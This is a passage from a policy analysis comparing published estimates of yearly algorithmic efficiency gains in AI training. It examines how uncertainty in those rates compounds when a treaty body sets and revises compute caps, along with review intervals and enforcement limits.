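Another gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any additional compute into more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. GPT-3, which followed the older advice, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the newer rule. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this gain experimentally but calculated it from published formulas, getting 3.7-fold for a run of 1.3 x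 10^22 FLOP and more for larger runs. An earlier calculation by Ho and colleagues also found that the gain grows with scale, from 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 to fourfold for Google's much larger PaLM.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the efficiency gains to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold and all the other changes together 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on training scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, since the factors multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, the total progress over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

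A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year. This is lower than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues but well inside their interval, so the two studies are compatible on the total amount of progress for large runs. They differ on its causes, which a treaty body needs to know to judge whether the rate will continue under a cap.

### Limits of the experiments and Ho's reply

The 3,360-fold estimate is extrapolated from very small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold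 a year.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows with scale. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the gap, since transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long passages. The experiments did not vary the training data, and the study covers no improvements after 2023.

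Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, responded in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts much of the criticism. He writes that nearly all existing estimates were misleading, because gains that researchers had credited to a steady flow of new algorithms may have come from better data or from scaling up a few old innovations. But he doubts that scale dependence explains everything. He calls it "heroically extrapolating" to infer savings at 10^23 FLOP from experiments at or below 10^18 FLOP, since the dependence on scale could itself change at larger scales. He also notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than innovations that need larger runs.

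Ho also reports that, with updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly factor widens to between 1.5 and 64, while the central figure stays at three. He adds that the equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be much faster or slower than the estimate, perhaps as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

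Even so, the Epoch AI essay ends with a higher figure than the 2024 study. Ho's best guess, based partly on newer estimates from benchmark scores, is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that sources still differ on the rate by an order of magnitude.

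### Consequences for a cap

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies these findings to the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. It uses figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which extrapolated to larger runs and estimated a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, or 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). For runs held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year (doubling every 13 months). Forethought concludes that a threefold rate is too high for a world in which training runs cannot grow, that a fixed cap would hold better than its designers expect, and that the case for banning research on algorithms is weaker.

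The comparison with 10^18 FLOP overstates the effect under this treaty, because the proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP, a million times higher. At 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, slightly above the draft's approval threshold, Gundlach and colleagues still find a 2.1-fold efficiency gain a year. Architectural savings of this kind should be larger still at 10^24 FLOP, so the size of the permitted runs is a weak reason to discount the historical rate.

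A better reason is that developers have already made the changes responsible for most of the estimated gain. A treaty that starts now would take current methods as its baseline, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't add to later gains. When Gundlach and colleagues compare increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs, the efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the advantage stays at twofold, because the runs get larger but the methods don't change. A cap would stop runs from growing.

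Their figures allow a rough estimate of progress after the transformer. Without the 352-fold gain from the change of architecture, the remaining factors of 3.7 and 2.6 multiply to almost tenfold between 2017 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly puts improvements to the core learning algorithm at the transformer itself plus perhaps another tenfold since 2018. Including the published factors for better data and tokenisation raises the 1.5-fold estimate to about 1.9-fold a year, ignoring any overlap between gains.

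These figures are probably too low as a forecast for a treaty, since they leave out post-training. They also assume that mixture-of-experts designs bring a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains that increase with scale, and one of these studies found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. Replacing the twofold gain with the sevenfold one raises the estimate without data and tokenisation from 1.5-fold to about 1.8-fold a year.

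Scale dependence can also lead a treaty body to lower the cap too far, if the body measures a new method's compute saving on runs much larger than the cap and then cuts the cap by that factor. Suppose the method's advantage grows with scale as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, and the body measures the saving on runs of 10^26 FLOP. The saving would be about 3.6 times smaller on a run of 10^24 FLOP using the old method, and about 13 times smaller on one of 10^22 FLOP.

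The error can also go the other way, because some improvements help small runs more than large ones. Forethought mentions a study that found that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is scarce but stops being worthwhile when there is enough of it. A body that looked only at frontier developers could miss a method like this that helps people training below the cap. The threefold estimate also comes mostly from runs below 10^22 FLOP, so it may understate savings at 10^24 FLOP from improvements that, like the transformer, help more at larger scales.

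The transformer also shows that progress can come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Ho and colleagues, who assumed nearly the same gain at every scale, estimated 7.2-fold. At threefold a year, the first figure equals about four years of progress and the second almost two. An average of threefold a year can therefore include long periods of slow improvement and an occasional large gain, and a cap that falls by the same factor every year would lag behind when such a gain arrives.

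It is less clear whether a cap would prevent the next jump. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past innovations and found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect limits on compute to slow both the discovery of such methods and the benefit from them. But those amounts were small by the standards of the treaty drafts. Gundlach and colleagues report that the same Chicago team put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 20- to 50-fold for runs of about 10^19 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the compute at which Scher and colleagues would require developers even to report a run, so their limits on training compute would not have stopped anyone from discovering the transformer.

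## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

The threefold estimate describes how much less compute models need each year to predict text equally well. But governments would use a treaty to limit what models can do, and post-training can make a model far more useful without improving its text prediction. Several researchers have therefore estimated how much less compute, or money, it takes each year to reach the same benchmark score. Most of their estimates are higher than threefold, and all have wide margins of error.

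### Many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can compare models only for a short time. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and later ones all score near 100% on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues get round this by linking the tests through the models that took several of them. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. They then fitted this equation:

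score = σ(α_b x (C_m - D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%.

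A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. Only differences on this scale are meaningful, so Ho, Denain and colleagues chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark about what pronouns refer to, as the zero point.

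On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting 2.65. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The equation includes neither dates nor compute, so a steady rise is not built into the method. The rise reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms.

Reducing each model to one overall score hides its particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a software-engineering benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that uses images. A treaty body that tracked only the overall score could miss fast progress in one dangerous skill.

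### From scores to a yearly rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute using the equation introduced earlier, k x log(compute) + b, in which better algorithms raise b. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among non-distilled models at the capability frontier. The yearly saving in training compute is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

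The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for their sixfold estimate. This range runs from the lowest end of these three intervals to the highest, so it is not a confidence interval in the usual sense. Its upper part comes entirely from the Llama 3.1 models. The researchers are suspicious of that family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

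They also analysed the same scores in other ways. Including distilled models gave an estimate of fivefold. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gave ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.5. They expect this method to give too low a rate, because larger runs also tend to use newer methods, so it counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold.

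As a further check, they estimated the savings directly from the data, without estimating k. The first direct method, described earlier, measured catch-up progress in narrow capability bands. It gave savings of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold across ten bands.

The second direct method holds compute fixed and measures how capability rises. It compares a model at the capability frontier with later models trained with about the same compute, within a factor of √2 either way. Across 19 compute levels, the best capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. If k is 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units corresponds to an elevenfold saving in compute, close to the median of the first method. At the levels nearest 10^24 FLOP, the prohibition threshold in two of the treaty drafts, capability rose by 0.3 units a year. This corresponds to about a sixfold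 saving, though each of those levels contained only four to seven models.

With both direct methods, an analyst can mistake a difference between two companies for a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless analyst would take this as a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to a more than 200-million-fold gain every year (5^12).

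None of these calculations holds the compute used per answer constant, so part of the measured reduction in training compute may come from reasoning models using more compute at inference instead.

### MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025, at 16- to 60-fold a year, including post-training. MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development, and a high rate strengthens its case for low caps and a ban on algorithmic research, so the method deserves close examination. Readers can examine it because MIRI published its data and code, along with a long list of weaknesses.

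The method resembles the first direct method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. MIRI takes training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, MIRI finds the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. It then fits a line through these record-setters. The main analysis includes only models whose compute Epoch AI rates as "Confident" or "Likely". The last column shows the weight MIRI gives each level.

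| Index level | Models at or above it | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
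| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

The "60×" in the title is a weighted geometric mean of these rates, rounded up from 57. MIRI calls the weights subjective. The unweighted median is 16-fold.

The weighted average depends heavily on level 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25-fold. The record-setting models at that level appeared within seven months in 2025, and the calculation extrapolates their steep fall in compute to a full year. The first was Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, and MIRI acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the fall at this level is still more than 3,000-fold a year, so the short period is as much of a problem as the unusual model.

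The levels also overlap, because a model that scores 50 counts at every level up to 50. At all five levels from 30 to 50, the last record dates from 10 September 2025. The twelve rates are therefore far from independent. Some variation between levels is normal anyway. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that an estimate at a fixed score is sensitive to the benchmark and threshold chosen.

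The median was fairly stable when MIRI changed the selection of models. It was 13-fold with only the "Confident" compute estimates and stayed at 16-fold without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, but rose to 70-fold when MIRI included models with poor compute estimates. MIRI also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But it generated many more tokens per answer, so it cost more to use.

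### Why the estimate may be too high

MIRI keeps distilled models in the data because developers who are catching up will normally use existing models to train new ones. The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues hardly changed when they included distilled models, so distillation may not explain much of the gap between the two studies. However, undisclosed distillation weakens this evidence.

Newer models may also score higher because developers trained them for the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. The Intelligence Index gives weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools, and MIRI notes that almost nobody trained models for this two years earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for such an effect in their own data by comparing benchmarks that developers report in their publicity with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units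 more capable on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With k at 0.168, it would equal about a twofold difference in compute. If the whole difference arose over two years, it would account for a factor of 1.4 a year, which is far too small to raise an estimate from threefold to sixteenfold.

Selecting the most efficient models adds another upward bias. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models, and a model whose compute it underestimates is more likely to set an efficiency record. Suppose eight equally efficient models have compute estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.7 times too low, even though no algorithm has improved. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold because a few models had wrong compute figures.

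The starting points can be misleading too. GPT-4, which has an index score of 21.5, counts as the first model to reach levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 because MIRI lacked data on earlier, weaker models. The lines for the lowest levels therefore start with far more compute than those levels required, so MIRI gives levels 5 and 10 less weight.

A commenter on the post objected that catching up with an inefficient model such as Grok 3 differs from catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that a single average describes neither case. After MIRI reran the analysis, the commenter withdrew the claim that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 accounted for the results, but still considered the method unreliable. MIRI and the commenter agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

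After considering other research, MIRI's own best estimate is a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. On that basis, it predicted that by 29 September 2026 a developer would match the index score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train, using about 1.9 x 10^23 FLOP (80% interval 1.9 x 10^22 to 1.9 x 10^24). The critic predicted 3 x 10^23. If either central forecast is right, developers could legally reproduce the capability within a year under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. At the slow end of MIRI's interval, doing so would still exceed the cap. MIRI expects the makeup of the index to change, so a fair check would have to use the 2025 tests.

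### Prices of open models

Developers often keep their training compute secret but have to publish their prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used these prices to estimate efficiency. They calculated the cost of running a model on an entire benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it processed by the lowest available price per token. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample is for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

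Counting the tokens used per question greatly changes estimates of how fast prices fall, because reasoning models produce long answers and can be cheap per token but expensive per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year for models on the frontier of price and performance. They contrast this with an Epoch AI analysis of prices per token, which found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold.

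For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

log(price) = β0 + β1 x logit(score) + β2 x t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 - score)), which undoes the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. β2 then measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score.

Lower prices can also come from lower profit margins or cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so prices should stay close to costs. At a fixed GPQA Diamond score, the price of open-weight models on the frontier fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a 3.22-fold yearly decline, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. A mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result, 3.28-fold.

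The hardware correction assumes that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year. However, the title of the Epoch AI analysis cited for this figure refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Using that figure would mean dividing by 1.3, which gives an estimate of 3.5-fold. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues based the 3.22-fold estimate on only 35 data points, after removing every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. With all 72 data points for open-weight models, the price of a given score fell only about 1.2-fold a year. Hardware costs fell faster, so the corrected factor is 0.85, with a 90% interval from 0.43 to 1.70, and these data show no clear gain from better algorithms. The researchers suggest that many developers were aiming at other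 goals, such as speed or skills outside the benchmark.

A treaty body has good reason to follow the frontier, because a cap has to allow for the working method that needs the least compute. But a filter that keeps a new model only if it is cheaper or better than each earlier one tends to produce a price decline even when the differences are due to chance. MIRI's estimate has the same weakness.

More fundamentally, these prices are for running a finished model, while a treaty cap applies to training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more data than would otherwise be efficient. According to research that Tadepalli cites, cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. The price at a given score would then fall even though training took more compute.

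The price data do little to confirm the threefold estimate for training, because the cost of running models and the compute needed to train them could have fallen at similar rates for different reasons. The difference between the two is easy to overlook because the estimated rates are so similar. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the price estimate (a halving time of seven and a half months) next to Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training (eight months) and a guess of about fourfold a year (six months) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

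### Tadepalli's pooled estimate

Tadepalli combines four published estimates into one to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without additional hardware. The answer depends on how much more work a given amount of inference compute can do each year, so Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight and divides the other half among three estimates of training efficiency.

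Tadepalli expresses the rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. A doubling each year is 0.69 log points.

| Estimate | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a GPQA Diamond score, open-weight models | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute of language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
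| Improvements that save the same share at every scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. The range is 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or about 1.5- to 7.5-fold.

These weights suit Tadepalli's question but not a treaty on training. The three training estimates alone average 0.67 log points, or about 1.9-fold a year. That average is low because one of them, from the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, is only 0.09. It leaves out the gains that grow with scale, including those from the transformer. The full pool would give threefold a year if that estimate were dropped and the relative weights of the other three stayed the same.

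The pool also leaves out MIRI's estimate and the sixfold estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, although Tadepalli uses their study to check a different input. All three training estimates in the pool rest on older data, so the pool contains no measurement of how post-training has changed the compute needed for a given capability. Replacing the 0.09 with the sixfold estimate would raise the result to 3.3-fold.

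The range understates how much the four estimates disagree. Tadepalli calculates it by averaging the uncertainty within each study, ignoring how far apart the studies' central estimates are. As a result, one of the four estimates, 0.09, lies well below the bottom of the range. That estimate also has no published interval, so Tadepalli gives it the same relative uncertainty as the pre-training estimate. Even with this narrow range, the efficiency rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the model, and Tadepalli calls for better measurements of it.

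### Comparing the estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. This range includes the central figures for pre-training and prices and, at its upper end, the benchmark estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, but not MIRI's estimate. The top of the range is only three times the bottom, a smaller ratio than in any of the confidence intervals below. A treaty body should therefore not treat twofold and sixfold as the limits of what is plausible.

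| Source | What falls each year | Period | Data | Central yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image recognition | 2012–2019 | Retrained public models | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | About a decade from 2012 | Published results | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute at fixed text-prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 231 language models | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
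| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training compute at fixed loss, for large runs | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 (if the scaling gap varies by 25%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Training compute at fixed capability | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks; 12 models for the slope | 6 | 1 to 50 (across three families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct method | Training compute at fixed capability | 2023–2025 | 6 to 12 models per band | 10 | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
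| MIRI | Training compute at fixed capability | 2023–2025 | Up to 80 models per level | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2 to 200 (80%, around a forecast of 20) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Training compute, including post-training | Recent years | Judgement from several studies | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 35 data points | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
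| Tadepalli | Mainly inference compute for fixed tasks | 2012–2025 | Four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute, through better algorithms | Not specific | Review of research | None given | 2 to 6 |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. The price estimate measures the cost of running models, and Tadepalli's pooled estimate gives it half the weight, so neither can contradict an estimate for training. The gap between about threefold for text prediction and sixfold or more for benchmark scores may also arise because benchmark scores reflect post-training and longer reasoning as well as pre-training, which would make the combined rate higher.

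The periods also differ. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the growth rate of frontier capability roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Larger training runs contribute to that growth, so the doubling does not prove that algorithms improved faster. The published figures can't show how much of the gap between threefold and sixfold comes from the change in measure and how much from a real acceleration.

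The sixfold, tenfold, 16-fold and 57-fold estimates all describe the fall in training compute needed for a given capability over almost the same years, and all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates. They differ mainly because the analysts chose different capability scores, models and ways of averaging. More accurate compute figures and more models tested under the same conditions would bring the estimates closer together. Until then, MIRI's median is a better summary of its data than the 57-fold average, which depends on subjective weights and one extreme level.

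The estimates at fixed capability are the most relevant to a cap on training, and they make a rate above threefold likely once post-training is included. MIRI overstates this when it writes that the data from 2023 to 2025 are not consistent with threefold, since threefold lies inside both its own 80% interval and the range that Ho, Denain and colleagues give for the same quantity.

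## How uncertainty about the rate compounds in a limit

Published estimates of the efficiency rate come as wide ranges, but a treaty body has to turn them into a single cap. If the body wants a run at the cap to achieve no more than it does today, it must divide the cap by the efficiency rate, g, once for every year that passes:

L(t) = L0 / g^t

L0 is the starting cap and t is the time in years. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP and uses four rates: 1.5-fold (a rough figure for pre-training since the transformer), threefold (the usual assumption in the treaty literature), sixfold (the main benchmark estimate) and sixtyfold (MIRI's highest figure).

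| Yearly rate | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 x 10^23 | 4.4 x 10^23 | 3.0 x 10^23 | 11 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 x 10^23 | 1.1 x 10^23 | 3.7 x 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 x 10^23 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 4.6 x 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 x 10^22 | 2.8 x 10^20 | 4.6 x 10^18 | 1.1 years |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 40 after one year, 1,600 after two and 64,000 after three. If the body cuts the cap at rate g while the true rate is G, the cap is too high by a factor of (G/g)^t after t years. Suppose the body assumes that efficiency triples each year when it actually grows sixfold. After three years the cap is eight times too high, and a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 8 x 10^24 FLOP at the start, more than DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B needed. If the body makes the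 opposite mistake, the cap after three years is 4.6 x 10^21 FLOP, which is eight times too low, and the treaty bans runs that developers don't have to report today.

Ranges of yearly rates that look narrow also widen quickly when compounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year, so after three years the cap could be anywhere from 4.6 x 10^21 to 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP. Conversely, estimates of the total gain over many years can differ widely even when the yearly rates are close. One version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues puts the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold and another at 3,360-fold, but the yearly rates are 2.2-fold and 2.1-fold.

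Compounding also provides a check on the high estimates. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explains much of it, but isn't sure the numbers add up. At sixtyfold a year, the gain would be over 40 billion-fold. A rate that high may hold for a year or two of catching up with a recent model, but it is hard to believe over a longer period.

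### Three sources of uncertainty

The body's estimate can be wrong because of chance variation in the data, because researchers measured something other than what the body needs to set the cap, or because a sudden gain breaks the trend. More data mainly reduces the error from chance variation.

Ho says the intervals are wide mostly because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a long-lived benchmark. In a 2025 estimate that Epoch AI lists, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. The top of that interval is 20 times the bottom, so after two years the compute caps based on each end would differ by a factor of 400.

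As a rule of thumb, four times as many independent models would halve the width of such an interval on a logarithmic scale. The top would then be about 4.5 times the bottom, and caps based on the two ends would differ by a factor of about 20 after two years. In practice the interval would narrow less, because many models share developers, data and methods. New data can also widen an interval, and the one around the threefold estimate became much wider when Ho updated the data.

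Data cannot settle whether the cap should account for post-training, distilled models or longer answers, because this is a disagreement about what to measure. Much uncertainty remains even after the body has decided.

The forecasts in the debate over *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* give an idea of how uncertain the rate is. MIRI and its critic both forecast the compute needed to match the same DeepSeek model, and their central figures implied similar rates of 20-fold and about 13-fold. Although they agreed on the test, the starting model and the date, the critic's 80% interval ran from about 4 to 63, a 17-fold range, and MIRI's was wider still.

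Some errors come from how the rate is estimated, such as by assuming that all developers are equally skilled. If the developers with the best methods also carry out the largest runs, some of the gain from their skill is counted as a gain from compute, and the estimated rate is too low; if they use less compute than others, it is too high. Adding data on more models of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error. To correct it, the body would need data on how methods differ between developers, or experiments that vary the method and the compute separately.

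Nobody has measured the rate under a cap, either. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the past gain to growth in training runs, which a cap would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities would eventually stagnate if training runs stopped growing. But the same paper suggests that under a lasting limit researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical rate could therefore be too high or too low for a world with a treaty, and only data from such a world can show which.

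Even if the body knew the average rate exactly, it wouldn't know when the next large improvement would arrive. The transformer equalled almost two years of progress at threefold a year, even by the lower estimate. Epoch AI also lists an estimate of a roughly tenfold gain for the first reasoning models on tests such as GPQA Diamond, which is slightly more than two years' worth. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because they may come with little warning, whereas steady progress at the threefold rate would give governments plenty of time to see the agreement weakening.

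More data on ordinary models would hardly help estimate how often large jumps in efficiency happen or how big the next could be, because a decade of records contains only a few such jumps. The body can prepare for them by setting the cap with a margin or by making sure it can react quickly.

### What shorter review intervals can do

The formula's error grows with the time since the body last checked the cap against actual progress. The table shows how much too high the cap is at the end of one interval if the body assumes a threefold rate and progress is faster.

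| Time between reviews | True rate sixfold | True rate sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 times too high | 8,000 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 20 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

Frequent reviews reduce the error only if each one measures again how much compute the chosen capability requires. A body that meets every three months but keeps applying the same threefold rate makes the same total error as one that meets every three years. If each review takes a new measurement, the cap's error comes only from the latest measurement and any efficiency gains since then.

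Frequent reviews make slow progress hard to measure. If efficiency triples each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of only 1.3 in three months. If the body's compute figures are uncertain by a factor of two, it can't distinguish that change from noise and might move the cap for no reason. Sixtyfold yearly progress would reduce the requirement by a factor of 2.8 in the same period, which would be easier to detect. Quarterly reviews are therefore better for catching very fast progress, while a yearly measurement would be more reliable for tracking slow progress.

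More frequent reviews reduce the time during which developers can legally exploit a sudden efficiency gain, though not the size of the gain. If a gain is equally likely at any moment, it comes on average halfway between reviews. The cap would then be too high for about eighteen months with reviews every three years, or about six weeks with quarterly reviews, plus the time the body needs to take its measurements.

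The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules a general review conference every three years, which would be far too slow on its own, but the technical body can propose new limits in between. Its head can also change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, though such a change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. MIRI notes that this power would also cover advances in countries outside the agreement, where the treaty's ban on algorithmic research doesn't apply.

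### The enforcement floor

If the body lowers the cap far enough, unmonitored hardware can reach it, however accurate the estimate. The 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored perform about 1.4 x 10^21 FLOP a day, so a secret run at the original cap would take two years. This assumes 8-bit training at half the chips' top speed, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic".

Dividing the cap by some factor divides the time for a secret run by the same factor. To keep that time at two years, the body would have to shrink the permitted cluster by that factor too. The table shows both effects.

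| Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 8 H100s | Largest cluster that still needs two years | Reached at threefold a year | Reached at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 years | 4 years | 16 chips | At the start | At the start |
| 5 x 10^23 | 1 year | 2 years | 8 chips | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 146 days | 1 chip | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^22 | 7 days | 15 days | None | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

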